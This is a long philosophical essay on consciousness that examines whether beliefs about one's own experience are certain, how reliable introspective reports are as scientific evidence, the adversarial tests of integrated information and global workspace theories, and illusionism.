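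Laurence BonJour, Donald Davidson and John McDowell later argued that if an experience involves no concepts, a belief cannot follow from it as a conclusion follows from a premise. The experience could still cause the belief, but so could a blow to the head, which gives no reason to believe anything. In McDowell's words, a mere cause offers "exculpation where we wanted justification": it may free someone from blame for a belief, but it gives them no grounds for it.

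Chalmers replies that they have overlooked a third relation, in which an experience is part of a belief. He models his account on inference. When someone infers one belief from another, the content of the conclusion has to fit the premise, the premise has to produce the conclusion in the right way, and the person must be justified in believing the premise. For a direct belief, the content has to match the quality of the experience, the experience has to be part of the belief, and the person must be acquainted with the quality.

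The last of these conditions is the hardest to assess. Gertler points out that a judgement can be tied to what makes it true and still not be knowledge. If an evil genius makes me judge that an evil genius is controlling my thoughts, my judgement is true, but I don't *know* that it is. A judgement that contains an experience is tied to it more closely than one that is merely caused by it, but it is not obvious why a closer tie should give me a reason for my belief. Chalmers says that acquaintance gives me a reason, but he first introduces acquaintance simply as whatever relation enables us to form direct concepts. He also appeals to the common-sense view that feeling pain is a good reason to believe that one feels it. That is a reasonable defence against Sellars's followers, who have to explain why common sense is wrong, but it doesn't explain how acquaintance justifies a belief.

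### Truth without acquaintance

Barz, in *Infallibility, Acquaintance, and Phenomenal Concepts*, argues that acquaintance does not even explain why direct beliefs cannot be false. Suppose I say aloud, "I am uttering 'shoo-be-doo-be-doo' now", and use the quotation to refer to the sounds I am making. I cannot say this falsely, because I make the sounds by saying it, but nobody would suppose I have special insight into them. Barz calls a statement or judgement "self-verifying" if it could not exist without being true, and thinks "I am having *this*" is true for the same reason.

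Barz supports this with two comparisons. The judgement "I am not having *this*" relies on acquaintance just as much, but it is false whenever someone makes it. "I am thinking that it may rain" is true whenever someone thinks it, but he argues that it does not depend on acquaintance, since even a zombie might be able to think it. So relying on acquaintance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a judgement to be infallible.

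Barz also thinks infallible judgements are rarer than most of their defenders suppose, because "this" has to refer to the particular experience and not to a kind of experience. Suppose I look at a slightly irregular tomato and try to form a concept of the shape it appears to have. My mind might smooth out the bumps and leave me with a concept of a perfect circle. I would then be wrong to judge that I am having an experience of that kind, even though I used the experience to form the concept. Chalmers could say that this is not a direct concept, because its content does not match the experience. That would save his thesis, but the thesis would then apply to fewer beliefs, and it would be harder to know which ones.

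Chalmers can accept much of the rest. His argument that direct beliefs cannot be false uses only facts about how we form them, and he brings in acquaintance mainly to explain why they are justified. Barz allows that acquaintance might explain how I know that "I am having *this*" is true and its denial false. Barz's argument is a bigger problem for anyone who thinks these beliefs are infallible *because* we have a special insight into experience. If Barz is right, their infallibility is not evidence of such an insight.

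### Feeling cold at noon

Timothy Williamson argued in 2000 that people can have experiences that they are in no position to know about. He calls a condition luminous if one is in a position to know that it obtains whenever it does (Johnson 2021, *Disjunctive Luminosity*). If feeling cold is luminous, I can know that I feel cold whenever I do, whereas infallibility means only that I am never wrong when I believe that I feel cold.

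Suppose that I wake at dawn feeling freezing, warm up very slowly, and feel hot by noon. All morning I pay attention to how cold I feel, but I can't notice any change from one millisecond to the next. If dawn is at six o'clock, there are 21.6 million milliseconds before noon. *Luminous Margins* labels the moments t₀, t₁ and so on up to tₙ, where t₀ is dawn and tₙ is noon. Williamson's argument then goes:

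1. Suppose that feeling cold is luminous. Since I am paying attention all morning, I know that I feel cold whenever I do.
2. Knowledge requires a margin for error. If I know at one moment that I feel cold, then I still feel cold a millisecond later.
3. By lines 1 and 2, if I feel cold at any moment before noon, I also feel cold at the next.
4. I feel cold at t₀.
5. By line 3, I also feel cold at t₁, and so at t₂, and so on up to tₙ.
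6. But tₙ is noon, when I feel hot and not cold.

Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other, so either line 1 or line 2 is false. Williamson rejects line 1. If he is right, at some time during the morning I feel cold and cannot know it, however carefully I pay attention.

The case for line 2 is that my confidence falls gradually. Suppose I feel cold at one moment but not at the next. I cannot tell these moments apart, so I will be almost as confident that I feel cold at the second as I was at the first. My confidence at the second moment is misplaced, which means I was right at the first partly by luck. Being right by luck is not knowledge. Similarly, someone who looks at a crowd of exactly 10,000 people and judges that there are at least 10,000 does not know it, because the crowd would have looked the same with one fewer person.

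The argument resembles the ancient paradox of the heap, which starts from the claim that taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap and ends with a heap of no grains. Srinivasan's *Are We Luminous?*, which defends the margin for error, notes that Williamson means his argument to apply to nearly every condition. It reports critics' claim that the argument needs either assumptions like those behind the heap or an implausible account of knowledge. But the two arguments differ. Suppose "cold" has an exact boundary, so that I stop feeling cold at one particular millisecond. Then it is plainly false that whenever I feel cold, I also feel cold a moment later, but line 2 is still plausible, because I can't tell when I cross the boundary.

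A better reply is that the feeling and the belief may vary together. Schwarz, in *Luminosity and Infallibility*, begins with the principle that I do not know something if I would still believe it in slightly different conditions in which it was false. He argues that this principle causes no trouble if I can believe something without inference only when it is true. Suppose my belief that I feel cold disappears along with the feeling. Then I have no false belief at the next moment, and I could have known that I felt cold at the last moment I did, so line 2 is false at that point. *Luminosity Regained* also rejects Williamson's conclusion, and argues that our feelings and our beliefs about them may be unable to separate in the way his argument requires.

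Direct beliefs fit this reply well. Chalmers had said that when experiences change very quickly, the content of a direct concept would change with them at once. On his account, the belief "I feel *this*" could be true at every moment of the morning, with no nearby moment at which it is false. But I would not notice one such belief replacing another, so I could not tell whether I felt the same as a moment before.

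"I feel cold" is different because it applies an ordinary concept, and it is hard to see why I would stop applying that concept at exactly the moment I stop feeling cold. Schwarz thinks feeling cold is probably one of the conditions his reply covers. But if people can mistake cold for heat when they expect a burn, they can presumably also be a few milliseconds late in noticing that they no longer feel cold. Williamson's argument therefore looks strong against the luminosity of feeling cold, but much weaker against direct beliefs.

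The argument does not work against "I am having some experience" in this example, because I feel something at every moment of the morning as I go from feeling cold to feeling hot. If we replace "feeling cold" with "having some experience", the argument leads only to the conclusion that I am having some experience at noon, which is true.

Williamson would need a case in which experience itself gradually fades out to get a contradiction, as may happen when someone goes under an anaesthetic. There might then be a last trace of experience that the patient cannot know about. This example is doubtful, because the argument requires someone who attends to the question throughout, and a nearly unconscious patient has probably stopped making judgements. If it does work, it shows that having some experience is not luminous. But a person who is wide awake with a burnt hand is far from losing all experience,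 so the margin for error gives her no reason to doubt that she is having some. The certainty argument requires only that she can know this now, not that everyone can know it whenever it is true.

The margin for error also does not cover the possibility that she is a zombie, because it concerns only situations that differ slightly from the actual one. On Chalmers's view, a world of zombies would have different laws of nature. Someone who thinks she has no experience in the realist's sense, even when she is wide awake and attending to her hand, needs a different argument.

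## Private reports as scientific evidence, 1977 to 2026

Even if a woman with a burnt hand can be certain that she feels something, a scientist studying her cannot be certain in the same way, because he has only what she says and does and what his instruments record. According to the mildest version of the verifiability objection, scientists should rely only on evidence that other people can check. But researchers learn most of what they know about consciousness by asking people what they experience, so a strict version of this rule would exclude much of their evidence.

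Comte complained in 1830 that people who look inward never agree, but one cannot tell from disagreement alone who is wrong, or about what. Since the 1970s psychologists have found out more by asking people questions about themselves whose answers the experimenters already knew.

### What people get wrong about themselves

In 1977 the American psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published "Telling More Than We Can Know", a review of evidence that people often don't know why they do things. In one of their own studies, they asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers suggested that position might have mattered, almost everyone denied it. In another study, students memorised pairs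 of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and then had to name a detergent. Cues like this raised the share of answers such as "Tide" from 10 to 20 per cent, but students tended to explain their answer by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that they liked the box.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour much as an observer would, by thinking of a plausible cause. But they accepted that people know what their current sensations are. For example, a shopper may be wrong that softness made her choose a pair of stockings and still be right that they felt soft.

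Their evidence also came from groups, so it shows that position influenced many shoppers, but not which ones. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) remarked that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, yet no research programme had continued it. They offered an experiment of their own, which can identify individuals whose reports are mistaken.

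In that experiment, which Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, 120 people each looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected face, and then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time, and no more than 26 per cent when those they mentioned afterwards are included. They explained why they had "chosen" the rejected faces as confidently and in as much detail as they explained their real choices. Some reasons fitted only the rejected face, such as dark hair when the participant had picked a blonde, and others fitted only the original choice, such as a smile that was missing from the photograph in the participant's hand.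 The researchers called the effect "choice blindness".

However, people who say nothing may still have noticed. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran a version on a computer instead of using sleight of hand. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs and reported 56 per cent of the swaps. When the researchers explained what they had done, participants identified 84 per cent of the swaps, including most of those they had let pass. Of the ten people who had said nothing during the experiment, nine explained that they had thought the swaps were part of it. The researchers also measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, and found that they widened at the swapped pictures even when people kept quiet.

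The second experiment, with 23 people and black-and-white faces, was closer to the original. This time participants could later identify only 29 per cent of the swaps they had let pass. Their pupils still widened, but pupils might react to something the person never consciously noticed. The researchers have to ask participants whether they noticed, and by then the participants may have forgotten or may be guessing. The original 13 per cent is probably too low an estimate of how many swaps people noticed, but it is hard to say by how much. The mistakes were about a choice people had made a few seconds earlier and their reasons for it, and nothing in these experiments suggests that people were wrong about how the face in front of them looked.

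The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2008 that people are often wrong about their current conscious experience. He asks readers to attend to whatever emotion they are feeling and consider whether it is somewhere in the body and whether it involves images or thoughts. Most people cannot answer as confidently as they could describe the desk in front of them. He also thinks most people believe they see a large part of the scene before them sharply, and he tests this belief with an exercise that Dennett had made popular. A person looks straight ahead, holds a playing card out to one side, and slowly moves it towards the centre. People are surprised at how close it has to come before they can tell its suit. His third case is whether thinking has a feel of its own, apart from inner speech and images. Titchener and the Würzburg psychologists had disagreed over this about a century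 earlier, and Schwitzgebel infers that at least one side must be wrong about its own experience.

In reply to these cases, the philosopher Tim Bayne argues that boredom, anxiety and irritation may blend into one another, so that someone who can't say which she feels is introspecting properly but has no label that fits. In the card exercise, he argues, people correctly report that they can't make out the suit, and this introspection shows them that their general belief about their vision was mistaken. He also asks why we should generalise from the hard cases when there are easy ones too. He and Maja Spener argued that people's reports of what they see mostly match what they can do. For example, someone who says that she sees a card clearly can usually name it.

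Bayne's replies are good, but the dispute about thinking is harder to explain away because one side denies that a whole kind of experience exists. Schwitzgebel allows that introspection gets some obvious cases right, and he does not conclude that there may be no experience at all. His examples work only if readers have emotions and visual experiences to be wrong about.

### Patients who say that they are dead

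Some people make the much more basic mistake of saying that they are dead or that they do not exist. In 1880 the French neurologist Jules Cotard described a woman who said that she had no brain, nerves, chest or stomach, only skin and bones. She thought she did not need to eat because she would live for ever, and she later starved to death. Psychiatrists now use the name Cotard syndrome for delusions of this kind, which usually occur in severe depression. In 1995 German Berrios and Rogelio Luque reviewed 100 published cases and found delusions of non-existence in 69.

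Augustine thought even a madman could know he was alive. If these patients mean what they say, "I exist" is not indubitable, because they doubt it. The belief may still be infallible, because a patient who wrongly says he does not exist is not an example of someone wrongly believing that he *does*. It is unclear how literally to take the patients, since some stop eating or ask for burial, while others insist they are dead and carry on with their day.

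The certainty argument concerns the belief "I have experiences", which patients seem to doubt less often. In 2013 Vanessa Charland-Verville and colleagues described a 48-year-old man who, after trying to electrocute himself, was convinced that his brain was dead. A scan showed unusually low activity in large parts of his brain. He still agreed that his mind must be alive, since he could see, hear, think and remember, but he could not explain how this was possible without a brain. Some severely depressed people say that they no longer feel anything, but they often describe this as agonising.

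A defender of the certainty argument should not rely on the claim that nobody can doubt their own existence or experience, because what a person can doubt seems to depend partly on the state of their brain. The defender loses little by giving up this claim, since being unable to doubt something is not a good reason to think it true.

### What scientists may do with a report

A psychiatrist who writes "the patient says that he is dead" has recorded a fact without believing the patient. Dennett thinks that scientists should treat every report of experience in this way. He calls the method "heterophenomenology", the study of someone else's experience from the outside, and it works roughly as follows:

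1. Record everything an observer can record about the subject, including the sounds she makes and what happens in her brain.
2. Treat the sounds as words, and the words as expressing what she believes.
3. Work out from her beliefs how the world and her own mind seem to her, as a critic might describe the world of a novel without asking whether the story is true.
4. Look for whatever in her brain causes these beliefs, and ask whether it resembles what she describes.

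If the woman with the burnt hand says that it throbs, the datum is that she believes it throbs. Neurath had similarly said that a protocol must name the observer and report what she said to herself.

Dennett argues for stopping at beliefs by considering two cases in which a person's beliefs and experiences don't match. If she has experiences that she doesn't believe she has, she can't tell us about them any more than an outside observer could. If she believes she has experiences that she doesn't have, we only have to explain her belief. But in the ordinary case she believes that her hand hurts, and it does. A phenomenal realist will say that we then have to explain both the belief and the pain. Dennett would answer that a full explanation of the belief will include whatever is really happening when her hand hurts. Although his method is neutral about whether her belief is true, the claim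 that a theory has nothing else to explain is not neutral.

Goldman argued in 1997 that scientists do not practise this neutrality. For example, people with blindsight, which results from damage to the visual part of the brain, say they see nothing in part of their visual field. Yet when they have to guess, they locate or identify things there much better than chance. Researchers conclude that the brain can process visual information without visual experience, which requires believing the patients' reports that they see nothing. A strict follower of Dennett could conclude only that these patients process visual information while believing that they don't see.

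Goldman therefore thinks that consciousness science already breaks the publicity rule, because only the patient can use the method that produces the crucial evidence. He thinks the rule should be dropped. A critic could propose a weaker rule that allows introspection once public methods have shown it to be reliable. Goldman rejects this too, because perception and memory would fail the same test. Nobody can check perception as a whole without perceiving something, or memory without remembering something.

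Piccinini thinks scientists can keep the rule that their methods must be public. He treats a person who reports an experience as a kind of measuring instrument, and her report as its reading. In descriptive experience sampling, the method he defends, a beeper goes off at random moments during the day. The person notes what she was experiencing just before the beep, and an interviewer later questions her about it. Piccinini counts this method as public because any trained investigator can collect the reports. He and Goldman therefore disagree less about what scientists should do than about how to describe it.

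Unlike Dennett, Piccinini lets scientists use reports as evidence about the subject's mind, provided they know how far to trust them. The experiments on introspective error help with this by showing that people are unreliable in reporting the causes of their choices. Researchers discovered this because they knew which stockings were on the right and which face the participant had picked. But they have no independent record of the pain itself, in the realist's sense, to compare with the report.

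Love (2026) notes in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* that self-report is still the gold standard in pain research, and that no biological marker can prove or disprove another person's pain. Researchers who proposed a brain scan as a test for pain would validate it against what patients say. A public measurement validated this way can hardly replace the reports, because its authority comes from them.

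Love nevertheless concludes that science cannot answer questions about experience at all, because scientific findings must hold from anyone's point of view and experience exists only from the subject's. He compares a science of consciousness to a science of the meaning of life. Surveys can show what people *think* the meaning of life is, but not what it is. Love thus accepts the mildest version of the verifiability objection while insisting that experience is real.

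His argument is more convincing about why there is experience than about when it occurs. DeBrota and List (2026) give a useful example in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*. When Christian List looks at his computer, "I am seeing a beige screen" is true from his standpoint and false from that of a reader looking at something else. But "Christian is seeing a beige screen" is true from everyone's standpoint. (They also consider whether reality contains irreducibly first-personal facts, which the sentence about Christian would leave out.) Similarly, it can be true from everyone's standpoint that the woman with the burnt hand is in pain, even if only she has direct evidence of it. Other people's evidence is indirect, like much scientific evidence.

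### A theory that begins with certainty

Most scientific theories of consciousness start with the brain and look for what goes with reports of experience. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, starts with the certainty argument. Its first principle is that experience exists, which each person is supposed to know immediately in his or her own case. According to *Conscious simultaneity with continuous motion* (2026), supporters hold that this is more certain than the existence of matter outside the mind. They add further axioms, which are meant to be true of every possible experience. *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* (2021) explains them in plain terms:

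- **Intrinsic existence:** an experience exists for its subject, and no outside observer can have it.
- **Composition:** it has distinct parts, such as green, grass and a ball.
- **Information:** it is a particular experience, different from every other one the subject could have.
- **Integration:** it is a single whole. Someone who sees a football pitch doesn't have one experience of the left half and another of the right.
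- **Exclusion:** it has a definite content, no more and no less, and flows at a definite speed.

Tononi then asks what a physical system would have to be like to have these properties. If an experience exists for itself, the system must be able to affect itself. If the experience is a single whole, the system must do something as a whole that its parts would not do separately. Tononi measures this with a quantity called Φ ("phi"). Roughly, Φ is how differently the system's present state would constrain its past and future states if the system were cut in two at its weakest point. If some cut makes no difference, Φ is zero. According to the theory, an experience is identical to the structure of causes and effects in a system where Φ is at a maximum.

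The theory needs testing like any other, because the certainty of its starting point does not extend to the rest of it. I may be certain that I am having some experience, but it is much less obvious that the experience has a definite content. Schwitzgebel's readers cannot say how much of a scene they see sharply. A supporter can answer that there is a definite amount and they fail to notice it, but then the axiom's certainty no longer comes from introspection. The step from the axioms to the physical requirements is even less secure, and Tononi and his colleagues present it as a search for a good explanation rather than a proof.

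### Two theories in the same experiment

Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, describe a field with more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness and few attempts to choose between them. They cite a review that found that only 7 per cent of experiments tested more than one theory, and only 15 per cent challenged a theory.

The Cogitate Consortium tried to do better by bringing together neutral researchers and supporters of two rival theories, Tononi's theory and global neuronal workspace theory. Global neuronal workspace theory descends from Baars's proposal and places much of the workspace in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Both sides agreed in advance on what each theory predicted and what would count as failure. The neutral researchers then collected and analysed the data. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), including Chalmers,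 Tononi and Koch, published the results in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

The 256 participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, one at a time, for half a second, one second or a second and a half. They had to press a button when one of two target pictures appeared. For 120 of them, the researchers measured blood flow in the brain, and for another 102 they measured its magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. The experiment tested three main predictions:

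| Question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers find information about what a person sees? | Mainly at the back of the cortex. Adding prefrontal activity should not help | Also in prefrontal cortex | Activity in both regions distinguished faces from objects. Only the back reliably showed which way a face was turned. Adding prefrontal activity did not help |
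| What happens while a picture stays on the screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture does | A prefrontal burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked how long the picture lasted. None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts |
| Which areas work in step? | Areas at the back, throughout the experience | Visual areas and prefrontal cortex, briefly | The measure chosen in advance supported neither theory. Another measure found brief links of both kinds |

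The results challenged both theories. The researchers considered the missing synchrony at the back of the brain the most direct challenge to integrated information theory, though only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, where some of it should have appeared. The workspace theory had a bigger problem in the missing second burst, because prefrontal electrodes responded strongly when a picture appeared and electrodes elsewhere detected its disappearance. Participants surely experienced the picture vanishing, so on that theory the workspace should have registered the change. Supporters of each theory published their own interpretations of the results.

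Ferrante and colleagues tested only part of each theory. They say the mathematical core of either theory is difficult to test directly, so they tested proposals about where and when the relevant brain activity occurs. A theorist could change those proposals and keep the core. The researchers also did not compare seeing something with not seeing it, since every picture was easy to see. Participants rarely had to report anything, which helped keep brain activity caused by reporting out of the results. The researchers instead assumed that people experienced which way a face was turned and how long it stayed visible. In a separate experiment, they used a surprise memory test to check that people were conscious of pictures irrelevant to their task. Their assumption is reasonable, but it rests on reports and on what each of us knows from our own case.

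*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that the more important lesson is about the measurements rather than the theories. Better recordings may help somewhat. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned tests in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from individual neurons much more easily than in humans. But the animals cannot say what they experience, so the experimenters will have more detailed recordings without the reports that connect brain activity with experience.

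### The unfolding argument

In 2019 Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger, Kathryn Hess and Michael Herzog argued that no experiment could support integrated information theory. According to the theory, a network without feedback loops, in which signals only move forward, has a Φ of zero and is not conscious, whatever it can do. Doerig and his colleagues objected that such a network can do anything that a network with loops can do.

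Suppose a small network hears three notes and has to name the tune. At each note it combines the new sound x with its own previous state s:

s₁ = f(s₀, x₁), s₂ = f(s₁, x₂), s₃ = f(s₂, x₃)

A network with a loop uses the same units three times, feeding each state back in. An engineer could "unfold" it by building three copies of the units in a row and passing each result on to the next copy. Nothing then goes back to an earlier stage, but the output is the same. A longer tune would need more copies, and an unfolded brain would be absurdly large, but the argument requires only that it is possible in principle:

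1. Scientists test theories of consciousness by relying on what subjects report, or on other behaviour.
2. For any network with loops, there could be one without loops that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. The two networks would therefore give the same reports in every experiment.
4. Scientists cannot use the difference inside the networks to decide which is conscious, because they are trying to find out which internal features matter.
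5. If the theory allows that the unfolded network is conscious, it is false, because loops are not necessary. If it implies that the unfolded network is not conscious, no experiment could support that claim, so it is outside science.

One reply is that the unfolding argument compares only networks' inputs and outputs, which can match even when the networks work differently. *When philosophical nuance matters* (2023) notes that the theory allows different materials to support consciousness as long as the network has the right abstract structure, which resembles functionalism at a finer level of detail. *Time consciousness* (2021) similarly says that the two networks differ in how they produce an output, not in when. Many functionalists also care about how a system works inside, and would deny that a giant table of stored answers has a mind just because it gives the right answers. Chalmers's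 argument about replacing neurons doesn't help Doerig and his colleagues, since it applies only to copies with the same detailed internal organisation.

This reply shows that the difference between the networks might matter, but not how to find out whether it does. For that, a supporter can appeal to the reasoning about distant photons. Scientists often test a theory where they can make observations and then apply it where they can't. If experiments on people repeatedly showed that experience disappears when certain loops stop working, that would be some reason to think that an unfolded network has no experience, whatever reports it produces.

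But human brains have both the loops and the functions that the loops make possible, and when the loops fail, people usually also lose the ability to report what they saw. A theory that experience depends on the loops may therefore fit all the human evidence as well as a theory that it depends on those functions. Researchers would then have to choose by simplicity, or by how well each theory fits the rest of science. Those grounds are weaker than a decisive experiment, but the claim in line 5 that evidence could give the theory no support is still too strong.

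In 2021 Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel argued that this difficulty extends beyond integrated information theory to any theory that bases its predictions on a system's internal workings while scientists rely on the system's reports to test them. If the internal workings can change while the reports stay the same, some possible system will contradict the theory. If the workings can't change without changing the reports, the predictions and reports always agree, and no experiment can refute the theory.

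### The dispute over pseudoscience

The dispute became public in 2023 when, after news coverage of the first Cogitate results, 124 researchers signed an open letter describing integrated information theory as pseudoscience. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* calls this a particularly low point in the debate. The signatories objected especially to the theory's implication that a grid of connected logic gates could be conscious while doing nothing, according to *Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time* (2024). In March 2025 *Nature Neuroscience* published a longer version of the accusation. Tononi and his colleagues replied that their critics were defending a rival paradigm in which consciousness is a kind of computation.

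"Pseudoscience" is hard to justify for a theory whose supporters committed themselves in advance to predictions and then published the one that failed. But the critics are right to question what those predictions tested. The claim that experience depends on the back of the cortex follows from Tononi's axioms only if we add his and his colleagues' assumptions about how that region is wired. The claim could be true even if experience has nothing to do with Φ, so confirming it would be only weak evidence that an idle grid is conscious. The grid is a problem because the tested part of the theory gives us little reason to believe the untested part, not simply because nobody can ask the grid what it experiences.

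In *Nature* in 2026, Tononi, Block and the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued that AI running on silicon chips is unlikely to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes. They distinguish consciousness from intelligence, which they take to include "doing, or performing functions". Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, objects that on this definition every capacity a cognitive scientist could measure counts as intelligence, however closely it resembles one that goes with consciousness in people. No measurement could then count in favour of consciousness, and the question would be settled by argument rather than experiment. He points out that scientists studying people compare conscious with unconscious processing, and have linked consciousness to functions such as making information widely available in the brain and monitoring one's own mental states. Tononi, Block and Seth could answer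 that these functions are evidence of consciousness in people only because people's reports link them to experience, and that the link may not hold in a machine. That would be a reason to give such measurements less weight, but not to ignore them, because a function can be evidence of consciousness without being the same thing as consciousness.

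## Illusionism and the claim that experience is too obvious to deny, 2016 to 2026

Scientists who study consciousness disagree about how far to trust people's reports, but nearly all assume that people have experiences to report. Illusionists reject that assumption. Dennett had defended such views for decades, and Frankish's *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016) gave them a name and a general defence.

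Frankish begins with an analogy to psychokinesis. If some people seemed able to move objects by thought alone, scientists could accept the power and revise physics to make room for it, accept it and explain it by known forces such as electromagnetism, or conclude that it was a trick and find out how the trick worked. Frankish thinks we have the same choices about experience. Chalmers wants to add to the basic laws of nature, most physicalists try to explain experience with the science we have, and Frankish treats experience as an illusion and tries to explain how the illusion arises.

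### What illusionism denies and what it keeps

Frankish denies that any mental state has phenomenal properties, whether physical or nonphysical. Realists think these are the qualities that make it like something to be in a mental state. Frankish uses the word "experience" for whatever states the senses produce, so he can say that experiences exist but lack these qualities. He thinks there are no experiences in the realist's sense of the word.

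Frankish accepts almost everything else about the burnt hand. The person's brain registers the damage, her attention goes to the hand, she is distressed and wants to pull away, and she sincerely believes that it hurts. She can monitor some of her own brain states through introspection. But introspection leaves out nearly all the detail and represents a complicated state and its many effects as one simple, indescribable feel. Frankish calls the physical property that introspection misrepresents in this way "quasi-phenomenal".

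The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey compares brain states to an ungainly object built by Richard Gregory that looks, from exactly one angle, like a solid Penrose triangle, a figure that cannot exist in three dimensions. Humphrey thinks a brain state can similarly look unremarkable from every point of view except introspection. Gregory's object still looks impossible to people who know how he built it, and Frankish likewise doesn't expect pain to stop seeming real to people who accept his theory.

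Many physicalists hold the milder view that experience is real but is not private, indescribable or infallibly known, though people tend to think it is. Frankish calls this weak illusionism, and his own view strong illusionism. He asks weak illusionists what is left of a phenomenal property without those features. If they say it is only whatever causes us to believe in such properties, they agree with him, and if they say it is something more, they still have to explain it.

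Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, also thinks that only the strong view could remove the hard problem, though for a different reason. He argues that the problem arises as soon as there is something it is like to be us, whether or not this is private or indescribable. He adds that if he were a materialist, he would be an illusionist.

A natural objection is that illusionism refutes itself, because an illusion is an experience. When a straight stick looks bent in water, the viewer has a visual experience of a bent stick. John Searle argued that anyone who seems to himself to be conscious must be conscious.

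Frankish uses "illusion" to mean a false representation, which may be just a false judgement or a disposition to make one. The objection would succeed if he thought instead that introspection gives us an experience of having experiences. Chalmers agrees that Frankish's definition makes the view coherent. His example is people's mistaken belief that they see the whole scene in front of them in detail. We can explain this as a false judgement about the experience they have, without supposing that they have a second, fully detailed one. The strong illusionist says the same about all experience. Searle's objection relies on the ambiguity in "seem" that also affects Descartes's "I seem to see a light".

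Illusionism's coherence does not make it plausible. Frankish admits that he has to explain how a representation that isn't itself an experience can make pain seem so real and vivid, and he calls this the illusion problem. He had no detailed solution in 2016, but he thought it was a problem for ordinary science.

### Explaining the belief without the experience

Chalmers gives a more general version of this task the name "meta-problem". It is the problem of explaining why people think there is a hard problem. They say things like "I can't see how consciousness could be physical", and saying something is a piece of behaviour, so in Chalmers's terms the meta-problem is one of the easy problems. A solution would threaten his own view, and he states the threat as a debunking argument:

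1. What people believe about consciousness has a correct explanation that is independent of consciousness.
2. If there is such an explanation, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

The first line is plausible if physical processes explain everything people say and do. The second uses the same reasoning that makes belief in flying saucers suspect, and that atheists apply to belief in gods. The conclusion is about whether belief in consciousness is justified. It leaves open whether consciousness is real, but someone who accepts it loses the usual reason for thinking that it is.

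Chalmers replies first by distinguishing beliefs from intuitions, by which he means dispositions to make certain judgements and reports. A physical explanation may explain the intuitions, but on his 2003 account a belief about an experience contains the experience, so an explanation that leaves out the experience can't fully explain the belief. He also replies that acquaintance justifies our beliefs about experience, whatever caused them. A difficulty for both replies is that his zombie twin would give them too.

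His remaining reply is that "independent" can mean several things. A physicist could explain my belief that there is a table in front of me by describing only particles. That wouldn't undermine the belief, because the particles make up the table. To debunk a belief, we have to show that the thing it is about neither causes the belief nor makes up any of the processes that do. An explanation of our beliefs about consciousness doesn't show this merely by leaving consciousness out. This is the best of the three replies, but epiphenomenalists can't use it, because they deny that experience helps to produce what we say about it.

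Chalmers finds a second argument harder to answer:

1. There is an explanation of our intuitions about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
2. If so, and if those intuitions are correct, it is a coincidence that they are correct.
3. It is not a coincidence.
4. So our intuitions about consciousness are not correct.

Chalmers can't answer this argument by saying that beliefs contain experiences, because it is about intuitions, or by saying that acquaintance justifies those beliefs, because it is about coincidence. He can only deny that the explanation of our intuitions is independent of consciousness in the relevant sense. He is drawn to the idea that physics describes what certain processes do, and that consciousness is the thing that does it. Experience would then cause our judgements about experience. But it still looks like luck that consciousness has this role, because he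 admits that the same causal structure could apparently have existed with something else in the role, and would have produced the same judgements.

Hedda Hassel Mørch has suggested a way to remove the luck. On her view, experiences are by their nature causal powers, and Chalmers considers a strong version on which nothing else could play certain causal roles. If pain by its nature makes a creature try to avoid something, it is no accident that creatures in pain do so. But the strong version implies that zombies are impossible, at least if they must share our causal powers, so anyone who adopts it gives up a premise of Chalmers's best-known argument. A physicalist who identifies pain with a brain process can also remove the luck, because on that view the pain itself makes people complain. Frankish would ask whether this physicalist still believes in a quality, or only in a brain process that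 people mistake for one.

Frankish also has an argument that works whether or not experience is physical. He says that when something resists physical explanation and shows up from only one point of view, the simplest explanation is usually that it doesn't exist. The features of experience that Chalmers uses against physicalism therefore support illusionism at least as strongly, if we could be mistaken about experience. Frankish argues that we could be, because a mind has to represent something before it can think about it, remember it or report it. Any representation may be false, and we can check introspection only by more introspection.

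Chalmers would deny that acquaintance works by representation. Frankish replies that this protects the certainty but makes it useless, because I use a representation as soon as I say or think that my hand hurts. The certainty of acquaintance therefore doesn't extend to anything I say, even to myself. Claiming that the thought contains the pain, as Chalmers and Balog do in different ways, doesn't solve the problem, because containing something isn't enough to represent it. A symbol with iron filings in it doesn't represent iron just because the filings are there. Something has to make the thought about the pain it contains, and Frankish thinks that whatever does this could do it without the pain.

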